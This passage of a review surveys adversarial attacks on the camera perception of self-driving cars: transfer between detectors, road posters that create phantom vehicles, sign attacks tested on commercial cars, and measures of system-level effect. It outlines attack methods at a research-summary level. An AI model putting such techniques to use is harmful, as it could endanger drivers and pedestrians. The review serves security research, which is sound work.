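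However, the software also detected attacks that removed pedestrians from the segmentation map, with up to 96.89% accuracy on Cityscapes. The altered map can look like an ordinary street to a person, but the probabilities used to produce it still differed from those for clean images.

Two choices favoured the software. Its strongest version learned from images with a targeted attack, although simple entropy thresholds also worked well. The reported accuracies also use the best of 40 decision thresholds. The pedestrian attack had a budget of about 25/255, larger than in any of the FGSM tests. None of the attackers tried to evade the software. An attacker who knew about it could add a term to the loss that keeps the entropy normal, though this would somewhat weaken the rest of the attack.

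### Transfer to another detector

Chow and colleagues also measured how well TOG's untargeted attack transfers between detectors. The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC, in per cent. The attack was white-box where the row and column are for the same detector.

| Attack computed on | YOLOv3 | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.56 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
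| SSD300 | 56.87 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| SSD512 | 56.21 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 35.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.47 | 75.80 | 78.09 | 2.64 |

Even an untargeted attack usually loses most of its strength when the detector or image size changes. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN barely affect the two SSD detectors, although all three use the same type of network to extract features. Resizing the image weakens the attack even on the same detector. A perturbation made for YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels lowered mAP to 0.56% at that size, but only to 25.26% when the image was reduced to 352 by 352.

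For targeted attacks, Chow and colleagues show the transfer of one example image with a person and a bicycle. They computed the attacks on SSD300 and tried them on SSD512 and two versions of YOLOv3, the standard one and a smaller one:

- The hiding attack also hid both objects from SSD512. It fooled the smaller YOLOv3 without hiding them, and did not transfer to the standard one.
- The creation attack produced false objects on SSD512 and the smaller YOLOv3, though fewer on SSD512 than on SSD300.
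- The mislabelling attack with the least likely class as its target caused false objects on SSD512, and wrong labels or boxes on the two YOLOv3 models.
- The mislabelling attack with the most likely wrong class had no effect on SSD512.

A targeted attack can therefore turn into an untargeted one when it transfers, because the second detector makes a different error from the one the attacker chose. One image cannot show how often this happens, but it does suggest that the most likely wrong class, which worked well with white-box access, is not always the better target for transfer.

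One plausible reason targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones is that two detectors can share a weakness but make different errors because of it. Suppose a perturbation obscures the features both detectors use to recognise a person. The first might then output "no object" and the second "dog". An untargeted attack would succeed against both, but an attack meant to make the person disappear would succeed only against the first.

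### Transfer between segmentation models

Untargeted attacks on segmentation models can transfer much better than those on detectors. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, tested ten Cityscapes models, eight of them convolutional and two transformers. They compared existing attacks with their own, called BMAT, which works in three stages:

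1. BMAT computes a perturbation on the substitute model while temporarily adjusting that model's weights to resist it. The perturbation therefore cannot rely on quirks that a small change in the weights would remove.
2. It measures how well the result works on an auxiliary model and uses this to improve the starting point for the perturbation.
3. It runs an ordinary iterative attack from that starting point.

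The table gives the mIoU of four of the attacked models, in per cent. SegFormer and SETR are the two transformers.

| Attack computed on | Method | DeepLabV3 (ResNet-101) | PSPNet (ResNet-101) | SegFormer | SETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 80.20 | 78.34 | 76.54 | 78.10 |
| FCN | PGD | 8.09 | 6.83 | 33.96 | 42.09 |
| FCN | BMAT | 5.30 | 4.44 | 26.58 | 38.35 |
| SegFormer | PGD | 35.22 | 33.56 | 1.85 | 43.16 |
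| SegFormer | BMAT | 14.10 | 11.11 | 2.70 | 37.52 |

Even plain PGD transfers almost completely between convolutional networks. Transfer between a convolutional network and a transformer is weaker, and SETR keeps about half of its mIoU in every row. BMAT helps most when the attacker computes the attack on SegFormer and uses it on a convolutional network. Part of its advantage over PGD may come from the auxiliary model, which PGD does not use.

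An attack that is stronger with white-box access can transfer less well. On a smaller DeepLabV3, CosPGD reduced mIoU to 0.64% and PGD reduced it to 0.81%. When Liu and colleagues tested the same perturbations on the larger DeepLabV3, mIoU was 20.31% with CosPGD and 15.02% with PGD.

Liu and colleagues measured only the loss of mIoU in their segmentation tests, so their results do not show whether an attack aimed at a chosen label map would transfer equally well. Metzen and colleagues' static attack suggests that it may not. When transferred to PSPNet, it did about as much damage as PGD does in the first transfer row above, but it did not produce the attacker's chosen map. That result comes from a single universal perturbation and one pair of networks.

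### Printed patterns that cause any error

An attacker using a printed pattern has less control over the image than one who can change every pixel. If causing any error is difficult, causing a specific error far from the pattern should be at least as difficult.

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested untargeted patches against four segmentation networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022). Their loss excludes the patch's pixels. Much like SegPGD, it shifts weight from correctly classified pixels to misclassified ones during the attack, but it does so as the number of misclassified pixels grows.

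The patches were first inserted digitally into Cityscapes images. The table shows the mIoU, in per cent, for the largest patch, which measures 600 by 300 pixels and covers about 8.6% of the image. The fixed patch stays in the centre during training, while the robust patch is trained at varying sizes and positions with random noise added.

| Network | No patch | Random pattern | Robust patch | Fixed patch |
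|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 60 | 38 | 28 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 54 | 19 | 5 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 65 | 45 | 9 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 67 | 1 | 0 |

They then put patches on billboards measuring 7.5 by 3.75 metres in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested all the networks except PSPNet at three locations. Compared with a random pattern, the fixed patches now lowered the mIoU by at most two points, and patches optimised for the exact position of each billboard lowered it by at most 13.

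Nesti and colleagues printed a one-by-two-metre poster and tested it outdoors on ICNet. The poster changed the labels in a considerable area around it but not in parts of the image farther away, and its effect weakened as the camera moved away.

A poster with such a short reach could hardly hide a pedestrian across the street. However, Nesti and colleagues optimised their patches to damage as many pixels as possible. A patch optimised only for the pixels of one distant pedestrian might reach farther, so their result does not set a strict limit for targeted patches.

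### Printed patterns that cause a chosen error

A chosen error is easier to achieve at or near the adversarial pattern. In their overview of attacks on detectors, Chow and colleagues describe a printable attack by Eykholt and colleagues (2018) that can make a detector either miss an object or detect one that isn't there. None of the three patch attacks in the overview is meant to produce a chosen wrong label. The printed stop signs in *ShapeShifter* are meant to do so, and the pattern is again on the object whose label the attacker wants to change.

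For creation, the attacker does not even need a real object. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, designed posters that lie flat on the road and make a detector report a vehicle there. The attack, called AdvRoad, targets detectors that combine the car's cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. It has two stages:

1. The attacker trains a network to generate posters that cause false vehicles and also resemble real road surfaces, using more than 2,000 road images cropped from drone photographs.
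2. For a particular scene, the attacker adjusts the generator's input until it finds a poster that works especially well there.

Wang and colleagues rendered two-by-four-metre posters into street images from the nuScenes dataset, placed seven to ten metres from the car, and made 2,000 attempts per detector. An attempt succeeded if the centre of a reported object was within a set distance of the poster's centre, regardless of the object's reported size and orientation.

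The table gives the success rates in per cent. For comparison, it includes a random pattern, a flat photograph of a real vehicle, and the same places without a poster. R50 and Swin-T are image-processing networks on which the detectors can run.

| Detector | No poster, 2 m | Random pattern, 2 m | Vehicle photo, 2 m | AdvRoad, 2 m | AdvRoad, 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, R50 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 23.3 |
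| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 28.8 |
| BEVDet4D, R50 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 17.7 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| BEVFormer, R50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 8.2 |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 8.9 |

A creation attack can therefore succeed often, even though its poster covers only a small part of the scene. Optimising the poster helps more on some detectors than on others. On BEVDet4D with R50, a photograph of a vehicle works almost as well as AdvRoad, but on BEVFormer with R50 the photograph rarely works. The detectors reported objects with a confidence as low as 0.1, so a system with a higher threshold would probably report fewer false vehicles.

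The last two columns show that, with everything else the same, requiring the false vehicle to appear within 0.5 metres instead of 2 metres reduces the success rate on every detector by more than half. The attack may not cause all of this imprecision, since the success rate with the vehicle photographs also fell, from 30.4% to 6.3% on BEVDet with R50. An attacker who only wants the car to react to something ahead may not need the extra precision.

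Wang and colleagues note that hiding a real object usually requires physical access to it, whereas a poster requires only a free stretch of road. How hard a targeted attack is in practice therefore depends partly on where the attacker can put the pattern. Creating a false vehicle with a poster may be easier than causing a wrong label on the far side of the street, even though the first goal is targeted and the second could be part of an untargeted attack.

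### What a direct comparison would need

The answer appears to depend on the conditions. An attacker who has the model's weights and controls every pixel can choose the error with little loss of success, at least when the goal is to hide a common class or produce a class to which the detector already assigns a fairly high probability. The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks appears much larger when an attack transfers to a different model, but the evidence for targeted attacks is limited to one example image for detectors and one universal perturbation for segmentation. For printed patterns, the size of the gap is unclear because Nesti and colleagues tested only untargeted patches on segmentation, and Wang and colleagues tested only targeted posters on three-dimensional detection.

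None of these experiments optimised a separate attack for each goal and then scored both attacks by both tests. For a hiding attack, such an experiment would need four rates on the same images and with the same budget:

| | Any error | Pedestrian hidden, rest preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Attack optimised for any error | rate 1 | rate 2 |
| Attack optimised to hide the pedestrian | rate 3 | rate 4 |

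The gap in difficulty is the difference between rate 1 and rate 4. If rate 3 exceeds rate 1, the untargeted attack was too weak for a fair comparison. Rate 2 measures how often the chosen error occurs by accident. With white-box access, rates 1 and 4 might both reach 100% at a budget of 8/255, so the experiment would also need to measure the smallest budget at which each attack works. Testing the same perturbations on a second model would show how much of the gap comes from transfer.

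## Does a fooled model change what the car does?

If a detector misses a stop sign in one frame, the car may still stop. Shen and colleagues describe the software that usually follows detection. A tracker links detections from successive frames into moving objects, and a prediction module estimates where each object will go. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and the controls carry out the plan. An attack achieves system-level success only if its error persists through these stages and makes the car do something wrong, such as braking for nothing or failing to stop at a stop sign.

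### What can absorb an error

Some errors happen too early to change what the car does. If a detector misses a pedestrian 80 metres away but detects them at 60 metres, an emergency braking system set to act at 30 metres will still brake at 30 metres, as it would have without the error.

Other sensors can also correct the camera. Radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may detect a vehicle the camera missed. Shen and colleagues describe a 2021 defence by Liu and colleagues that compares camera detections with lidar detections. It still recognised attacks that targeted both sensors at once, but it ran too slowly to keep up with the sensors.

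The main obstacle for a hiding attack is usually how long it must last. Trackers typically keep an object for up to three seconds after its last detection, or 60 frames at 20 frames per second. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 98% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. If it hides the pedestrian in 90% of frames, the chance is about 0.2%. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so these figures probably understate the attacker's chances.

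Getting a tracker to accept a false object takes much less time. Trackers commonly accept a new object only after a few detections in a row. If three are enough and a false pedestrian appears in half of all frames, again independently, the chance of getting three in a row within one second is about 79%.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) presented the first attack on the tracking of several objects at once. According to Shen and colleagues, the paper estimated that an attack on the detector alone could succeed up to 98% of the time without affecting the tracker's results. The paper's own attack shifts the detected boxes so that the tracker assigns the object a wrong path. The object stays visible, so the attacker does not have to wait for the tracker to forget it.

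Wang, Luo and colleagues, in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), examined hiding attacks in a complete system. They combined three published attacks and four detectors with tracking, planning and control, which let them measure outcomes such as collisions. They identified limitations that keep the earlier attacks from strongly affecting driving, and designed SysAdv, a stop-sign patch, to overcome them. Wu and colleagues later used SysAdv to test their AdROD defence.

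### Three attacks on four commercial cars

Some of the same researchers then tested commercially sold cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4 under an agreement with the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

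Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already worked across different models in the physical world: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, then put the printed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The three attacks, two models and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, and the team tested each in three drives.

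The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, normally too far away to detect it, and drove towards it at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

The table shows the number of successful runs. The second column gives the success rate against unfamiliar models that each attack's original paper reported.

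| Attack | Originally reported (%) | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, speed limit | C3 and C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |

Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Only two of the 30 combinations worked: RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5. Each worked all three times on C2's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE, which had the highest reported rate and had previously fooled a commercial car, never worked here.

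Three runs are too few to show that an attack is fully reliable, because one that works 70% of the time would succeed three times in a row in about a third of such tests. The low speed also helped the cars by giving the software more time to detect the sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four, so "at least" is hard to justify.

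This test is closer to driving than a test of the detector's output alone, but it still measures what the car displays. A driver who sees the stop sign will stop whether or not the display shows it. The result matters more for drivers who rely on the display and for cars that respond to signs themselves.

### A sign that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues looked for reasons for the low success rate and found that most of the cars keep detected signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving the car past the place where the sign had been.

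C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it was visible for one second and then out of view for a minute. C1 never kept a sign in memory. C2 displayed the stop sign until it had passed the sign's location, and all three cars displayed the speed limit as they drove past. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, because the car clears the sign from memory when it reaches a certain place, whereas a tracker clears it after a fixed time.

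A hiding attack has to work during the whole approach to defeat such a memory, since one second of clear detection is enough to store the sign. A creation attack can fail for most of the approach and still succeed, because the car also stores false signs.

Memory cannot explain all the failures. C1 has no memory, yet all 18 runs against it failed. The only car the attacks fooled, C2, has memory. Poor transfer to unfamiliar models probably accounts for many of the failures. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor.

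### Why hiding is at least as hard as creation

Wang and colleagues turned this into two success measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for creation attacks, which they call appearing attacks. They need three quantities:

- d is the distance at which the model normally starts to detect the sign.
- v is the speed of the car.
- t is the shortest viewing time in which the car can memorise a sign.

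The car covers v · t metres in the time it needs to memorise a sign, so the approach contains m = d/(v · t) stretches in which it could do so. Researchers usually measure success in n distance ranges, such as 0–5 metres and 5–10 metres. If h_i and a_i are the shares of frames in range i in which hiding and creation succeed, the measures are:

```
SysHA = Π(i = 1 to n)  h_i^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − Π(i = 1 to n)  (1 − a_i)^(m/n)
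```

The exponent m/n adjusts for ranges that are longer or shorter than the stretches, and equals 1 when the two match. In that case, SysHA is the chance that hiding succeeds in every stretch, and SysAA is the chance that creation succeeds in at least one.

Suppose a sign is visible for five seconds and the car needs one second to memorise it, which gives five one-second stretches. Each attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each stretch, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences of successes and failures. Hiding works only if it succeeds in all five stretches, so SysHA is 1/32, or 3.1%. Creation works if it succeeds in at least one, so SysAA is 31/32, or 96.9%. A measure that averages over frames would give both attacks 50%.

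The same reasoning holds for other success rates, as long as both attacks have the same one. An attack that succeeds in every stretch also succeeds in at least one, so creation works whenever hiding would. Creation also works when only some stretches succeed. The two are equally hard only if there is a single stretch, or if the attacks always succeed or always fail.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate, as the results for five stretches show (in per cent):

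| Success in each stretch | SysHA | SysAA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 96.9 | 93.8 |
| 90 | 59.0 | 99.999 | 40.9 |
| 99 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 4.9 |

Wang and colleagues write that the gap can be 93.8 points or more. That figure is the maximum for five stretches, and the gap can exceed it only with more stretches. The maximum is 50 points with two stretches and 99.8 with ten.

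### Older attacks, scored again

Wang and colleagues reprinted the three attacks, photographed them outdoors on stop signs from up to 30 metres away, and scored them by both methods. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over memorising times from 0.05 to 1 second. The transfer results are averages over six detectors, including YOLOv8 and DETR. All values are percentages.

| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, SysHA |
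|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

RP2 and FTE have a higher SysHA after transfer than with white-box access, even though they hide the sign in fewer frames. This is probably because their white-box results vary widely with distance. One weak range is enough for the car to store the sign. RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and FTE dropped to 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres.

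SysHA also depends strongly on the memorising time, which Wang and colleagues know only to be one second or less. RP2's calculated white-box score at 30 mph is about 15% if the car needs a full second to memorise a sign, but 2.3% if it needs half a second. The published score of 6.6% is an average over very different cases.

The formula also treats the stretches as independent. An attack that works against a particular car is likely to work in several stretches, and one that doesn't work against it will probably fail in all of them. SysHA may therefore be too low and SysAA too high, although their order would stay the same.

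Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. With white-box access, the hiding version of SIB succeeded in about three times as many frames as the creation version, but its SysHA was 45.1%, while the creation version's SysAA was 87.6%. After transfer, SysHA was 12.4% and SysAA was 64.2%.

Some refinements of creation attacks also improve SysAA much less than they improve the average over frames. For a version of RP2, one design raised that average by about 22% but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version nearly always produced at least one detection.

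A defence can defeat a hiding attack by revealing the sign in one stretch, but it must work in every stretch to stop a false sign.

Wang and colleagues did not test mislabelling attacks, whose success would depend on how the car's memory handles conflicting readings of the same sign. A car might read a 25 mph sign as 45 mph from far away and correctly from nearby. The attack succeeds if the first reading stays in memory, but if a later reading replaces it, the attack has to work in the last stretch before the sign.

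### Objects that cars read as signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a creation attack on sign recognition. DiffSign uses an image generator to produce pictures that people see as advertising or graffiti but that a sign-recognition model classifies as a traffic sign. The attack is targeted because the attacker chooses which sign. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, for example, could make a car slow down suddenly in front of other traffic.

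DiffSign succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types. This was about 3.6 times the rate of NDD, an earlier attack based on image generators, and 4.9 times that of SIB. It succeeded in 97% of tests on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial cars, with two types of sign.

The 97% is far above the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured, as expected if cars remember what they detect. But the two studies used different attacks with different goals, hiding a real sign and producing a false one, so comparing the figures does not show how much of the difference is due to memory.

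Ma and colleagues also used PASS, a simulation platform for testing attacks on whole driving systems, to measure what a vehicle would do. DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every test, and the earlier attacks caused none.

The complete failure of the earlier attacks is a reason not to rely on SysAA alone. Ma and colleagues' comparison implies a physical success rate of roughly 17% for SIB. If SIB had that chance of success independently in each of five stretches, SysAA would be about 61%, yet neither SIB nor the other earlier attacks ever stopped the simulated car. The simulated system may not remember signs as the commercial cars do, or the attacks may have failed in every frame. Either way, a low average success rate does not guarantee that a creation attack will occasionally affect the car.

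### Detection accuracy and safe driving can part ways

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues tested whether a car can still find a safe path around obstacles when its detector is attacked. They passed the output of two attacked detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, to a motion planner. Both detectors locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras. In each of 600 street scenes from KITTI, the planner had to plan a path to a point 15 metres away, with the car either keeping its lane or moving to the lane on the left or right.

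Their main measure, the safe driving rate, is the share of scenes in which the planner finds a path that does not lead to a collision:

```
safe driving rate = (share of scenes with a planned path) · (1 − collision rate)
```

Here the collision rate is the share of planned paths that hit something.

Zhang and colleagues call their two attacks a perturbation attack and a patch attack, but the attacks also differ in their goals. The perturbation attack uses PGD to raise the loss on the correct boxes, so it is untargeted. The patch attack trains a small round patch to make the detector report boxes that the attacker has chosen, so it is a creation attack.

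The table compares detection accuracy with safe driving, both as percentages. Average precision (AP) covers KITTI's easiest category of objects. The perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 0.4 per step.

| Detector and attack | AP | Safe, keeping lane | Safe, moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.94 | 95.8 | 83.0 |
| DSGN, perturbation, 1 step | 21.99 | 96.0 | 82.2 |
| DSGN, perturbation, 3 steps | almost 0 | 95.8 | 81.5 |
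| DSGN, patch at random position | 63.85 | 95.8 | 82.6 |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 56.47 | 95.3 | 82.1 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch at random position | 53.17 | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch on the intended side | 47.82–50.07 | 54.7 | 71.2 |

The untargeted attack removed almost all of DSGN's measured accuracy but did not make lane keeping less safe. The patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's AP by about three points when placed at random, but the safe driving rate for lane keeping fell by 15 points.

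Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the false objects appear. The perturbation produced many false boxes, but almost all were beside the road, outside the car's planned path. They suspected that the roadside's varied texture makes false detections easier to cause there. When they replaced that texture with road surface in example images, the false boxes there disappeared. The patch produced only a few false boxes, but some blocked the car's path.

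Without an attack, the safe driving rate for Stereo R-CNN was 88.1%. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the random patches by position, the rate was 74.4% with the patch on the side the car was meant to move toward and 90.1% with it elsewhere. However, for a move to the right, a patch placed deliberately on the right did less damage than one placed at random, which does not fit the explanation.

The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. A detection counted as correct only if its three-dimensional IoU exceeded 0.7, and Zhang and colleagues note that the perturbation slightly shifted the boxes of real objects. Some of the lost AP may therefore come from cars that the detector found but placed slightly wrong, an error that a planner can tolerate more easily than a missing car.

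The safe driving rate can also fall without more crashes. With the patch ahead of the car, the share of scenes in which the planner found any path for keeping the lane fell from 96.4% to 57.5%, while the collision rate rose from 1.1% to 4.7%. Most of the drop in the safe driving rate therefore came from scenes in which the planner found no path. On a real road, the car might then stop or hand over to a driver.

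Untargeted attacks can still make driving less safe, and creation attacks do not always work. A stronger perturbation lowered Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate for keeping the lane from 95.3% to 87.4%, and the patch had almost no effect on DSGN. The planner worked from a single moment in each scene, so the experiment did not test whether a false object lasts long enough to affect the car's driving.

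### A vehicle that seems to cut in

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, used a sequence of frames and judged the attack by the car's braking. They covered a vehicle with a fixed pattern that looks different from each angle. As the self-driving car approaches, the detector places the vehicle a little further from its true position in each frame. The tracker and the prediction module process this growing error as movement, so the vehicle seems to be cutting into the car's path.

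This targeted attack shifts a vehicle's reported position without hiding, creating or mislabelling anything. The detector still reports one vehicle of the right class, so a measure based on those three errors might miss the attack completely. In the main experiments, the average shift was 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. If the box around a 1.8-metre-wide vehicle moves sideways by 0.52 metres, its IoU with the true box is still 0.55, enough for a correct detection at the usual threshold of 0.5.

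Ju and colleagues tested three detectors, each with two combinations of tracker, prediction module and planner. They counted an attack as a success if the car braked at 3.0 m/s² or more within the three attacked frames. At that rate a car loses almost 11 km/h every second.

For sedans and SUVs driving ahead on the right in the same direction, Ju and colleagues optimised the pattern on four fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest. The success rate averaged 55.3% with one combination and 62.2% with the other. The highest published rate, 87.5%, is for vans, where the attack succeeded in seven of eight scenes. They optimised and tested that pattern on the same scenes, so the result does not show how well the attack would work in new ones.

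How steadily the shift grows seems to matter more than its size. Without the loss term that makes the shift grow evenly from frame to frame, the final shift was 0.51 metres and the car braked hard in 26.7% and 41.7% of scenes with the two combinations. Without training on varied positions and angles, the final shift was only 0.43 metres, but the car braked hard in 46.7% and 48.3% of scenes. Tracking can therefore protect a car against erratic errors but still pass on consistent ones.

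The attacker needs to know the detector, but not the software that uses its output. In the final frame, a pattern optimised for one detector moved that detector's box by 0.43 to 0.68 metres, but moved a different detector's box by at most 0.13 metres. Ju and colleagues chose scenes in which the other vehicle was already close to the car's future path, and they added the patterns to recorded images digitally. The success rates therefore apply to situations that favour the attacker and do not measure how a painted vehicle would affect a real car.

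### How little driving evidence there is

Few researchers measure how an attack affects what the vehicle does. Of the works that Shen and colleagues surveyed in 2022, 25.4% included such a system-level test, and the share was 7.4% for attacks on camera-based object detection. In comparable surveys, almost all attacks on drones and voice-recognition systems were tested at the system level.

Shen and colleagues built PASS mainly around simulation because self-driving test vehicles are expensive (they cite a price of about $250,000) and attacks meant to cause crashes are dangerous to test on the road. When they used PASS to test stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector often contradicted the results for the vehicle.

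Shen and colleagues report that attacks behaved similarly in their simulator and in the physical world, which supports the use of simulation. But simulated results also depend on the chosen tracker and planner, and manufacturers do not publish theirs. The tests on commercial cars avoid this problem but cover only traffic signs and a handful of models. No comparable test shows whether a commercial car would brake for a pedestrian whose box covers only their legs, as PASR assumes, or for a false vehicle on one of the AdvRoad posters.

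The evidence for segmentation is weaker still. Shen and colleagues' survey lists two attacks on camera-based segmentation, and neither included a system-level test. Metzen and colleagues removed pedestrians from label maps, and Bär and colleagues did the same with cars, but neither group connected the altered maps to a planner. The effect would depend on how the car uses the map. If the planner uses it to find free road, a pedestrian relabelled as road could be in danger. The same error might not affect the car's driving if a separate, working detector still reports the pedestrian to the planner.
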